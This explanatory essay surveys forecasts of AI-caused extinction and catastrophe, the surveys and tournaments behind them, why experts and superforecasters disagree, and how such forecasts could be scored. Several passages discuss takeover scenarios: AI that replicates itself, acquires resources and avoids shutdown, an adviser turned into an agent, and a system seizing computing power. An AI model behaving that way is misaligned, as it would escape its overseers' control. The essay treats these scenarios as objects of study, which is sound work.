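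Several other well-known estimates aren't tied to a date either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" and Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Axios reports estimates of 10–20% from Hinton for extinction and up to 20% from Elon Musk.

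The table below separates answers by time horizon. "Catastrophe" means that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Group figures are medians unless otherwise noted.

| Horizon | Who answered, and when | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Williams, 2026 | Extinction, if there is no regulation or slowdown | 70% |
| To 2030 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.01% |
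| To 2030 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% |
| To 2030 | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.35% |
| To 2030 | LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Catastrophe | 0.1% |
| To 2030 | LEAP experts, 2026 | Catastrophe | 0.3% |
| To 2030 | 272 experts in the Delphi study, 2025 | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | Above 10% for each of 18 risks |
| 10 years | Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Above 10% |
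| 10 years | Hinton, 2026 | Extinction | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| 10 years | Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover | About 35% |
| To 2050 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or permanent loss of control | From "low" to 60–80% |
| To 2100 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | 2.13% |
| To 2100 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.38% |
| To 2100 | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe | 12% |
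| To 2100 | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 3% |
| To 2100 | LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Catastrophe | 2.4% |
| To 2100 | LEAP experts, 2026 | Catastrophe | 5% |
| To 2100 | 59 summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% (mean 34%) |
| About a year after human-level AI | Legg, 2011 | Extinction | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| No date | AI researchers, 2016 and 2022 | Extremely bad long-run effect | 5% both times |
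| No date | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| No date | 1,489 AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10% (mean 18%) |
| No date | Irving, 2026 | Extinction | About 50% |
| No date | Nanda, 2026 | Extinction | At least 10% |
| No date | Hinton, earlier estimate | Extinction | 10–20% |
| No date | Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
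| No date | Amodei | Catastrophe for civilisation | 10–25% |

Journalists sometimes change the time frame when they repeat a forecast. A summary in the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's forecast as a chance of extinction "this decade", but he wrote "within the next decade". If the risk were spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030.

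### How the question changes the answer

Some of the estimates in the table differ because the questions cover different outcomes. In the tournament, AI experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was four times as likely as extinction, and superforecasters thought it was between five and six times as likely. Questions that count permanent disempowerment include futures in which nobody dies, and respondents don't agree on what "disempowerment" means. One summit attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if people as they are today no longer existed.

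The wording of a question can change people's estimates even when the outcome is the same. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" future advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the same outcome caused by AI advances in general. One person couldn't consistently give both answers, because the general question already includes loss of control. The gap could have arisen because different people answered the two questions, but it is more likely that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

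Questions about arrival dates produce an even larger discrepancy. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

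The answer format had the largest effect when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the general public. The median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one version of the question and one in 15 million with another. The versions differed in the example probabilities they showed and in whether they asked for a percentage or for odds, and either difference could explain the gap. Experts are more used to probabilities and may be harder to sway. But the tournament's background material on AI included a list of earlier forecasts and surveys, which could have moved participants' estimates towards those numbers.

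The 10% figure is now familiar enough that language models repeat it. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models' answers match the median of the 2024 survey, but they are weak evidence about the risk because developers train language models on what people have written.

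### Who agrees to answer

Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2024 survey responded. Suppose, as an invented example, that 15% of the researchers who would answer 10% or more respond, but only 7.5% of the others do. If half of the respondents then answer 10% or more, only a third of all the researchers contacted would have given that answer, and the median for the whole group is lower than the published one.

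Some sceptics stay away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions came from the perspective of people worried about existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a similar complaint about the framing. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust the method is. The low response rate could have biased the results heavily, but nobody can measure the bias without knowing what the nine tenths who did not respond think. The rate does not by itself show a bias, because people may ignore a long questionnaire for reasons unrelated to their views.

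Selection may also make the forecast dates too early. People who are optimistic about what AI can achieve are more likely to become AI researchers, and so to be among those AI Impacts contacts. They might expect powerful AI sooner than outsiders do, but they might also expect it to turn out well, so selection could raise or lower their estimates of catastrophe.

Selection is much stronger when a group meets because of the danger. One critic of the February survey wrote that the summit's organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with one cluster of ideas, which in his view made up about 30% of thinking on AI safety. He added that the organisers had given attendees memos by central members of that cluster, and he worried that people would take the result as the field's consensus. A defender of the survey replied that many attendees had probably completed it before reading the memos.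 Another reader pointed out that people who worry about the harms of present-day AI but don't expect AGI soon would be unlikely to attend such a summit. This could explain why the attendees agreed so closely on dates. The middle half of their median dates for AGI ran from 2031 to 2036, whereas the middle half for full automation in the 2023 survey of researchers ran from about 2045 to after 2120.

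People who attend public events on AI risk are similarly self-selected. Before an event on existential risk from AI, organisers at Harvard University asked the audience a version of the 2023 question. The mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. Self-selection is only part of the explanation, because the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and were asking more than two years later. Estimates also differ by employer among people who study the risk. In *existential risk from ai survey results*, which covers 44 people, those from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave much higher estimates than the rest.

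Estimates from named individuals are the most selective. Palisade Research found its interviewees through its own contacts. It acknowledges that most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. People who consider the risk negligible have little reason to publish a number for it, and some reject the idea of estimating it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says a scientific claim has to be one that people can prove or disprove, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The low figures for the coming years therefore come mostly from panels whose organisers asked every member for a number.

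### Worries and policy preferences

In another survey, only 3% of AI researchers named an existential threat as their main worry about AI. The other 97% don't necessarily think extinction is very unlikely, because people's main worry doesn't show how probable they think each danger is. If every researcher gave extinction a 10% chance but was certain that AI would spread false information, they might well all name false information. A researcher who gives extinction only a 1% chance might still name it because so much is at stake.

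*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. They could want this because they fear extinction or because they fear for people's jobs, so their support for a slowdown doesn't give us a probability either.

A forecaster who thinks catastrophe unlikely may still support regulation. One of Hanania's readers suggested that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or restrict AI before it does great harm. LEAP's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If they took this into account when estimating the risk of catastrophe, their estimates would be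 higher for a world without such restrictions.

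## Why informed people disagree

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about an eighth of the AI experts' figure, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results.

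### Eight weeks of argument

The organisers recruited 22 people because they disagreed with each other. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

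The sceptics prepared by reading essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and most also questioned experts on AI risk in seminars. Both groups argued on a forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with somebody from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

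The study's forecasters were estimating the chance of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which the study defined more narrowly than usual as extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive and working but powerless would not count.

After eight weeks, the median sceptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. The most worried sceptic, at 2%, was still below the least worried member of the concerned group, at 2.4%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so even this small convergence came partly from the news.

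### What the answer to a question is worth

Much of the work went into finding cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. Participants and organisers thought of about 250, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others.

A good crux is a question whose answer the forecaster can't already predict and would change her estimate a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. If it doesn't, she must lower it to 15.7%, because 0.35 × 0.28 + 0.65 × 0.157 = 0.20.

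The study measures the value of a question by how much its answer would improve a forecaster's expected score. Suppose Alice's penalty is −log₁₀ of the probability she gave to whatever actually happens. If she gives the catastrophe a probability p, she expects a penalty of

H(p) = −p log₁₀(p) − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p).

At present that is H(0.20) = 0.2173. After a "yes" it would be H(0.28) = 0.2575, which is higher because 28% is closer to even odds and so leaves her less certain. After a "no" it would be H(0.157) = 0.1887. Before she learns the answer, she therefore expects a penalty of

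0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887 = 0.2128.

The question's value is the difference, 0.2173 − 0.2128 = 0.0045. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would cut the penalty to zero, giving it a value of 0.2173, so the question has about 2% of the oracle's value. The concerned group's better questions had about this value. When each participant picked the question most informative to them, the median value was 5% of an oracle's for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

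A similar calculation shows whether the answer to a question would bring two people's views closer together. The best question by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Blake and Yael, the study's names for two participants, had a typical disagreement about it.

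| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The two sides start 22.7 percentage points apart. A "yes" would widen the gap to 30.3 points, and a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. The study combined their estimates of the chance of a "yes" into a single figure of about 22%, which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. On average, then, the answer would remove about one point of disagreement, or about 5% on the study's logarithmic measure.

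Even that depends on Yael being too worried about the near future, because the gap shrinks on average only if the chance of a "yes" is below her 31.5%. If 31.5% is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, since a forecaster can't expect evidence to move her own estimate in a particular direction.

### Which questions mattered

The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. Before considering any of the questions, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of catastrophe and the median sceptic gave 0.1%.

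| By 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned / sceptics | Chance of catastrophe after a yes: concerned / sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction by 2100 at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% |
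| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
| The American economy grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% |

The question about economic growth was uninformative to the median member of either group, although growth is a popular subject in arguments about AI. Both groups learned most from people like themselves. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds, and the most informative of the 2030 questions for the concerned group was whether alignment researchers would change theirs. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would ignore the result. That question would therefore probably push the groups further apart, since a "no" would make the concerned participants more worried and leave most sceptics' views unchanged.

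Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated their peers' opinions as a sign of what else had happened by 2030, and were not simply planning to follow the crowd. That is reasonable, but it also means neither side expects the other to judge the evidence well.

Many of these questions can be answered "yes" early but can't be answered "no" until the deadline. The question about superforecasters depends on a survey in 2030. In mid-2026, LEAP's median superforecaster gave a 2.4% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, so a 5% forecast for extinction still looked far off, although LEAP is a different panel.

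People may also react to events differently than they predict. One question was about two disasters caused by AI, the second much larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that such disasters would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. When the group spent an hour on nearly the same question, the median answer was 17%, below their starting estimate.

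### Where the two groups part

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, including the large mammals that died out on most continents. Neither record is a close match, because humanity has never lived alongside superhuman AI and the species that died out didn't design or train humans. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to exterminate them all.

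The groups also differed in how far they trusted long arguments. Sceptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, as Demski did, while concerned participants listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive, as Soares does. One concerned participant called these approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". This difference explains why a theoretical solution to alignment would nearly eliminate the concerned group's worry but leave the median sceptic's estimate unchanged. The sceptics wanted demonstrations, and a finding by METR that AI had the three dangerous abilities would raise their median estimate tenfold.

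Both groups expected similar progress up to a point. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But the median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics expected that many important tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that organisations would take a long time to adopt new systems. This is probably the most important difference for a ten-year forecast, because someone who expects the change to take four centuries has little reason to worry about the next decade, whatever they think AI would do afterwards.

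Sceptics were more confident that people would notice dangerous behaviour by AI and act on it. They gave a median 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Concerned participants expected competition to make companies careless. Yet three of them became less worried during the study because of what governments and the public were doing, although their group had rated most policy questions as fairly uninformative.

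The groups also disagreed about how likely AI was to develop goals that would lead it to kill everyone. The median estimate of the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the sceptics. The sceptics accepted that such goals were possible but saw no good reason to think them much more likely than harmless ones.

The gap looks different for the broader group of disasters the organisers also asked about: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted how much risk even sceptics saw over a thousand years.

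| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(These are medians of separate answers, so the columns need not add up.)

For 2100, the concerned group's final estimate was more than 150 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe, but less than five times theirs for the broader disasters. The gap in percentage points was larger for the broader disasters, at about 27 compared with about 20. The sceptics' estimates for these disasters show that they don't regard AI as harmless, but the two groups come close to agreement only over the full thousand years. Some sceptics called their own figures worryingly high, and one saw no reason for governments to respond differently if the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% rather than 25%.

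The concerned participants often disagreed. Six of the eleven thought a year of explosive economic growth before 2070 would be a sign of lower risk, since it would suggest that people could control powerful AI, while the other five thought it would be a sign of higher risk. They also disagreed about what it would mean if METR's tests found dangerous abilities. Some thought it would mean less time to prepare, and others were reassured by the idea of tests good enough to find them.

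### A disagreement from 2011

In an early exchange, Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, traced their disagreement to a particular step. They spoke by phone in May 2011, with Amodei on the call, about whether the Singularity Institute's research was useful, and then argued by email until late June (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn put the chance of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits, without a date, and the chance of a hard takeoff this century in double digits too.

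Amodei objected to the whole framework. Tallinn had compared safety research to defusing a bomb, and Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that the actions people associate with defusing it might set it off. He thought the most likely outcome was that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would not apply to what happened. Neither he nor Karnofsky gave a probability of disaster to compare with Tallinn's.

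Karnofsky objected that an AGI could work like Google Maps. It would predict the result of every possible action, score each result against what the user wants, and report the best plan. It wouldn't carry out the plan, just as Google Maps doesn't drive the car. He argued that nearly all software had worked this way because people find it useful and safe.

Tallinn answered that someone could easily turn such an adviser into an agent by adding a short program that keeps asking it what to do next and carries out its answers. He added that developers would be tempted to ask it for improvements to its own code, particularly if they had competitors. He also doubted that prediction itself was safe, since a system trying to answer a very hard question might seize more computing power. Karnofsky thought prediction was just calculation. He also thought that the owner of such a machine could already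 get superweapons or cures from it, so would not need to let it act on its own.

Tallinn and Karnofsky did not differ much about timing. Tallinn gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and Karnofsky said this didn't sound unreasonable. They disagreed about whether the first AGI would be an adviser and remain one. On 24 June Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's position as at least 99% confidence that the first AGI would be an adviser, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10% simply because there were "too many ANDs", and probably below 1% once he considered the other evidence. Karnofsky said the summary wasn't exactly his view but captured his main intuitions.

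Here the worried person, Tallinn, was the one who doubted that a long list of conditions would all hold. If the three conditions were independent, each would need a probability of about 99.7% to give 99% together, which is very high confidence about how strangers will use a new machine. Tallinn's objection is strong against the 99% figure, but it doesn't establish his own, because an adviser that somebody turns into an agent may still do no lasting harm.

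The disagreement concerns only part of P(H | A and N). Karnofsky thought the adviser would be "enormously dangerous" in the hands of someone who wanted to control the world. He argued that research on Friendliness wouldn't help with that danger, and thought narrower AI would most likely make the institute's work obsolete before AGI arrived. His scepticism about the institute did not mean that he thought the risk was low.

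Both men were partly right about how people would use AI, because ChatGPT began as an adviser and Auto-GPT soon turned it into an agent.

### Unfamiliar or unconvinced

In the 2023 study, explaining the arguments for concern barely raised the sceptics' estimates, which suggests that unfamiliarity with those arguments was not the main reason the estimates were low. The sceptics rejected the arguments despite understanding them at least well enough to repeat them. When the organisers asked each participant after the project for the best three arguments on both sides, the sceptics named most of the points that the concerned group made for itself, including the difficulty of alignment, the pace of progress and instrumental convergence. The concerned participants described the sceptics' case equally well.

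Summarising an argument is a modest test of understanding, however, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper understanding might take longer than eight weeks. The organisers had also chosen sceptics who had held their position through an earlier tournament, so these sceptics were probably among the least likely to change their minds.

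Unfamiliarity therefore can't explain every low estimate, but the study doesn't measure how many it does explain. A machine-learning researcher who answers a long questionnaire between other jobs may never have heard of instrumental convergence, and might give a different estimate after 80 hours of reading. The new estimate wouldn't necessarily be higher, since all the concerned participants who changed their estimates during the study lowered them.

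## How such forecasts can be checked

An insurer can check its forecast of car crashes within a year, but a forecast of human extinction can't be checked this way. There are no past cases to count, and only survivors could look back on the forecast, so they would find that extinction hadn't happened, however probable it had been.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that governments should not act on estimates of existential risk from AI. They think forecasters cannot justify these estimates by counting similar past events, deducing a probability from a theory, or pointing to a record of good forecasts.

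Car insurers can forecast accidents by counting past ones because next year's drivers resemble last year's. People have tried to estimate the chance of extinction by AI by comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. They accept that the difference from car insurance is one of degree. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, pointed out that forecasters could compare a Greek exit from the euro, which would have been unprecedented, with other failed negotiations or other withdrawals from treaties.

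Astronomers can use theory to check forecasts of asteroid risk. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The risk from superhuman AI depends on inventions and political decisions, and nobody has a comparable theory of those.

The remaining way to check such a forecast is to look at the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so G's forecast for a one-in-a-million disaster would be ten thousand times too high. This affects only one forecast in a hundred and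 barely worsens G's score each time. With the logarithmic penalty that Rosenberg and colleagues used, F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, F would need about a trillion.

These totals are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, and luck in the events affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts are enough with the logarithmic penalty. If every event also has a true probability below 1%, about a thousand are enough. Somebody could run that test on rare storms or bankruptcies, and it would catch a forecaster who inflates every small probability, but it wouldn't show that the better forecaster of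 storms is also better at forecasting AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic penalty is infinite for a forecaster who gives zero to an event that happens, so one who is unsure has a reason to choose the higher end of her range. But an estimate near the higher end can be correct. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, she should report the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure and about 5,000 times the lower one.

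### Why people state numbers anyway

A government has to do something about AI, even if it only decides to wait, and its choice implies a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule would cost $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion. If the government compares only expected costs, the rule is worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe is above

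$10 billion / (0.5 × $100 trillion) = 0.02%.

A government that rejects the rule because nobody can estimate the risk is acting as if the risk were below 0.02%. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar judgement when they wrote that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of this if the uncertainty also applies to their own claim.

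A Metaculus employee added that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, using words such as "negligible" that readers interpret very differently. Michael Anissimov, who worked on The Uncertain Future, had defended numbers similarly. He told critics to stop taking them "so damn seriously" and to treat them as expressions of uncertainty. He valued experts who gave estimates because people can record an estimate, check it and revise it when evidence arrives, which is hard to do with "pretty likely". A sceptic on LessWrong answered that putting a made-up number through a formula still gives a made-up result.

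The sceptic is right that stating a number doesn't make a forecaster better informed. The calculation above shows only which probability would justify the rule, and a government that consults the 2022 tournament will find estimates of extinction risk both above and below 0.02%. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a political objection that the calculation doesn't address. They think a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants burdensome restrictions should explain their estimate to the public. This objection concerns the use of estimates to justify restrictions, and it gives no reason to think that the risk is low.

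### What one outcome can show

In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. On 11 February 2022 they gave about 70%, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The invasion favours the February forecast over the December one by a factor of about two, because the February forecast gave it about twice the probability. It doesn't show that 70% was correct, since it would favour a forecast of 99% even more.

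Survival is weak evidence about a forecast of extinction. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance over the decade, and another gives it one in ten thousand. If people are still alive in 2036, the first will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second nearly 100%, which favours the second by a factor of only 1.11. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right would now give the second about a 53% chance of being right.

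Forecasts of when AI will arrive are easier to score. Demski's 2012 forecast gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2017, 50% by 2027 and 90% by 2062. No such AI had arrived by 2017, as he expected, but someone who gave it no chance did slightly better. If none arrives by 2027 either, he will have done no worse than someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads and then sees tails. He admitted that he had doubled and halved his dates within minutes while thinking about the question.

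An essay published by Edge put the chance of AGI at about 1% within ten years and 10% within thirty. These figures came from multiplying the chance that the essay's reasoning was wrong by a probability more typical of AI experts. For example, a 10% chance of being wrong and an expert estimate of 10% would give 1%. Ten years without AGI would favour the 1% forecast over a 10% forecast by a factor of 1.1, while the arrival of AGI in that time would favour the 10% forecast by a factor of ten. A forecaster who gives a very low probability can therefore lose much more from one surprise than she gains from one uneventful decade.

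The same writer thought that an AGI, especially one that arrived quickly, would probably be "insane", because no long process of evolution would have made its mind stable. A decade without AGI can't test this claim, because it provides evidence only about P(A).

Yudkowsky was reluctant to give dates. Replying to Caplan in March 2016, he wrote that nobody had good knowledge of when AGI would arrive. He gave the example of Enrico Fermi, who, two years before overseeing the first reactor, expected useful nuclear power to be fifty years away. When Yudkowsky inferred a forecast from his own plans, he got a range of 8 to 40 years, or 2024 to 2056. He noted that some of that range only reflected how far ahead it was useful for him to plan. Few outcomes would count strongly against a forecast that wide.

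In the same comment, Yudkowsky made a claim that people could check. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. Yudkowsky described an unrestricted version, covering every human ability that a judge can test in an hour, and said he would be "pretty shocked" if an AI passed it and life was still going on as before two years later. People would survive the outcome that would prove him wrong, so they could observe it, though they might still argue about whether the AI had really passed.

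Forecasts can also fail because people act on them. One of Caplan's readers hoped that unfriendly AI would turn out like the "Y2K problem", the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. In the reader's view, little went wrong because people had spent years fixing the problem. A forecast of disaster if nobody acted could still have been right. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that it's especially hard to say what it would mean for nobody to act on AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

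### Results on shorter questions

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked about smaller events with nearer deadlines. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers, which its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, discusses in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

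| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same improvements in language models raised all of the scores, so the results aren't independent and the evidence favours the experts by less than that.

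The experts may also have done better on AI because they expected more from technology generally. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, and the experts missed by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering within their own field.

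Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than a rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such rules do badly when something abrupt happens, so their success on these questions is weak evidence about a hard takeoff.

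The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Trusting the tournament's best short-range forecasters would therefore not settle the argument. A relationship might still appear with more questions about AI, because some of the questions used to measure accuracy were about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons.

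Another experiment produced a similar ranking on AI benchmarks. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI scores on tests such as MATH with the actual scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters at the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. The review recommends holding frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away and recording how accurate each type of forecaster is.

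Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting milestones, because skill at predicting one AI milestone is some evidence of skill at predicting the next. Choosing milestones that matter is difficult. When they wrote, over 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought it had little relevance to policy, because the question defined parity by results on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

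For outcomes too far ahead to score, researchers have tried reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. In some tests, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. It relies on looking for the truth being the best way to guess what other careful people will answer. Once an organiser has published a median, as the 2022 tournament did, forecasters can more easily copy that median instead.

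More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes would favour the experts, who thought it nine times as likely as the superforecasters did. A no would be much weaker evidence for the superforecasters, who thought that outcome less than 10% more likely than the experts did.

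### A bet on the end of the world

A bet requires people to risk something on their forecast, but an ordinary bet on extinction makes no sense because the pessimist could not collect after winning. In January 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky solved this by having Caplan, the optimist, pay Yudkowsky $100 up front. If unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. As Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the pessimist has extra money to spend before the world ends if he is right, and otherwise the optimist gets his money back with more on top.

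The stakes look like even odds, since Yudkowsky gains $100 if the world ends and loses $100 if it doesn't. However, Caplan has to wait thirteen years, during which he could have earned interest. Let p be the probability that AI ends the world in time, and r the yearly interest rate after inflation. Caplan breaks even when

(1 − p) × 200 = 100 × (1 + r)^13.

| Interest rate after inflation | Break-even probability |
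|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

At a 2% interest rate, the bet favors Caplan if p is below 35% and Yudkowsky if p is above it, provided each cares only about expected money. At 5.5%, Caplan could have doubled his $100 without betting, so in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* he describes it as mainly a bet that interest rates will stay below 5.5%. Someone who would otherwise have to borrow at 6% should take Yudkowsky's side even if he thinks the world is perfectly safe.

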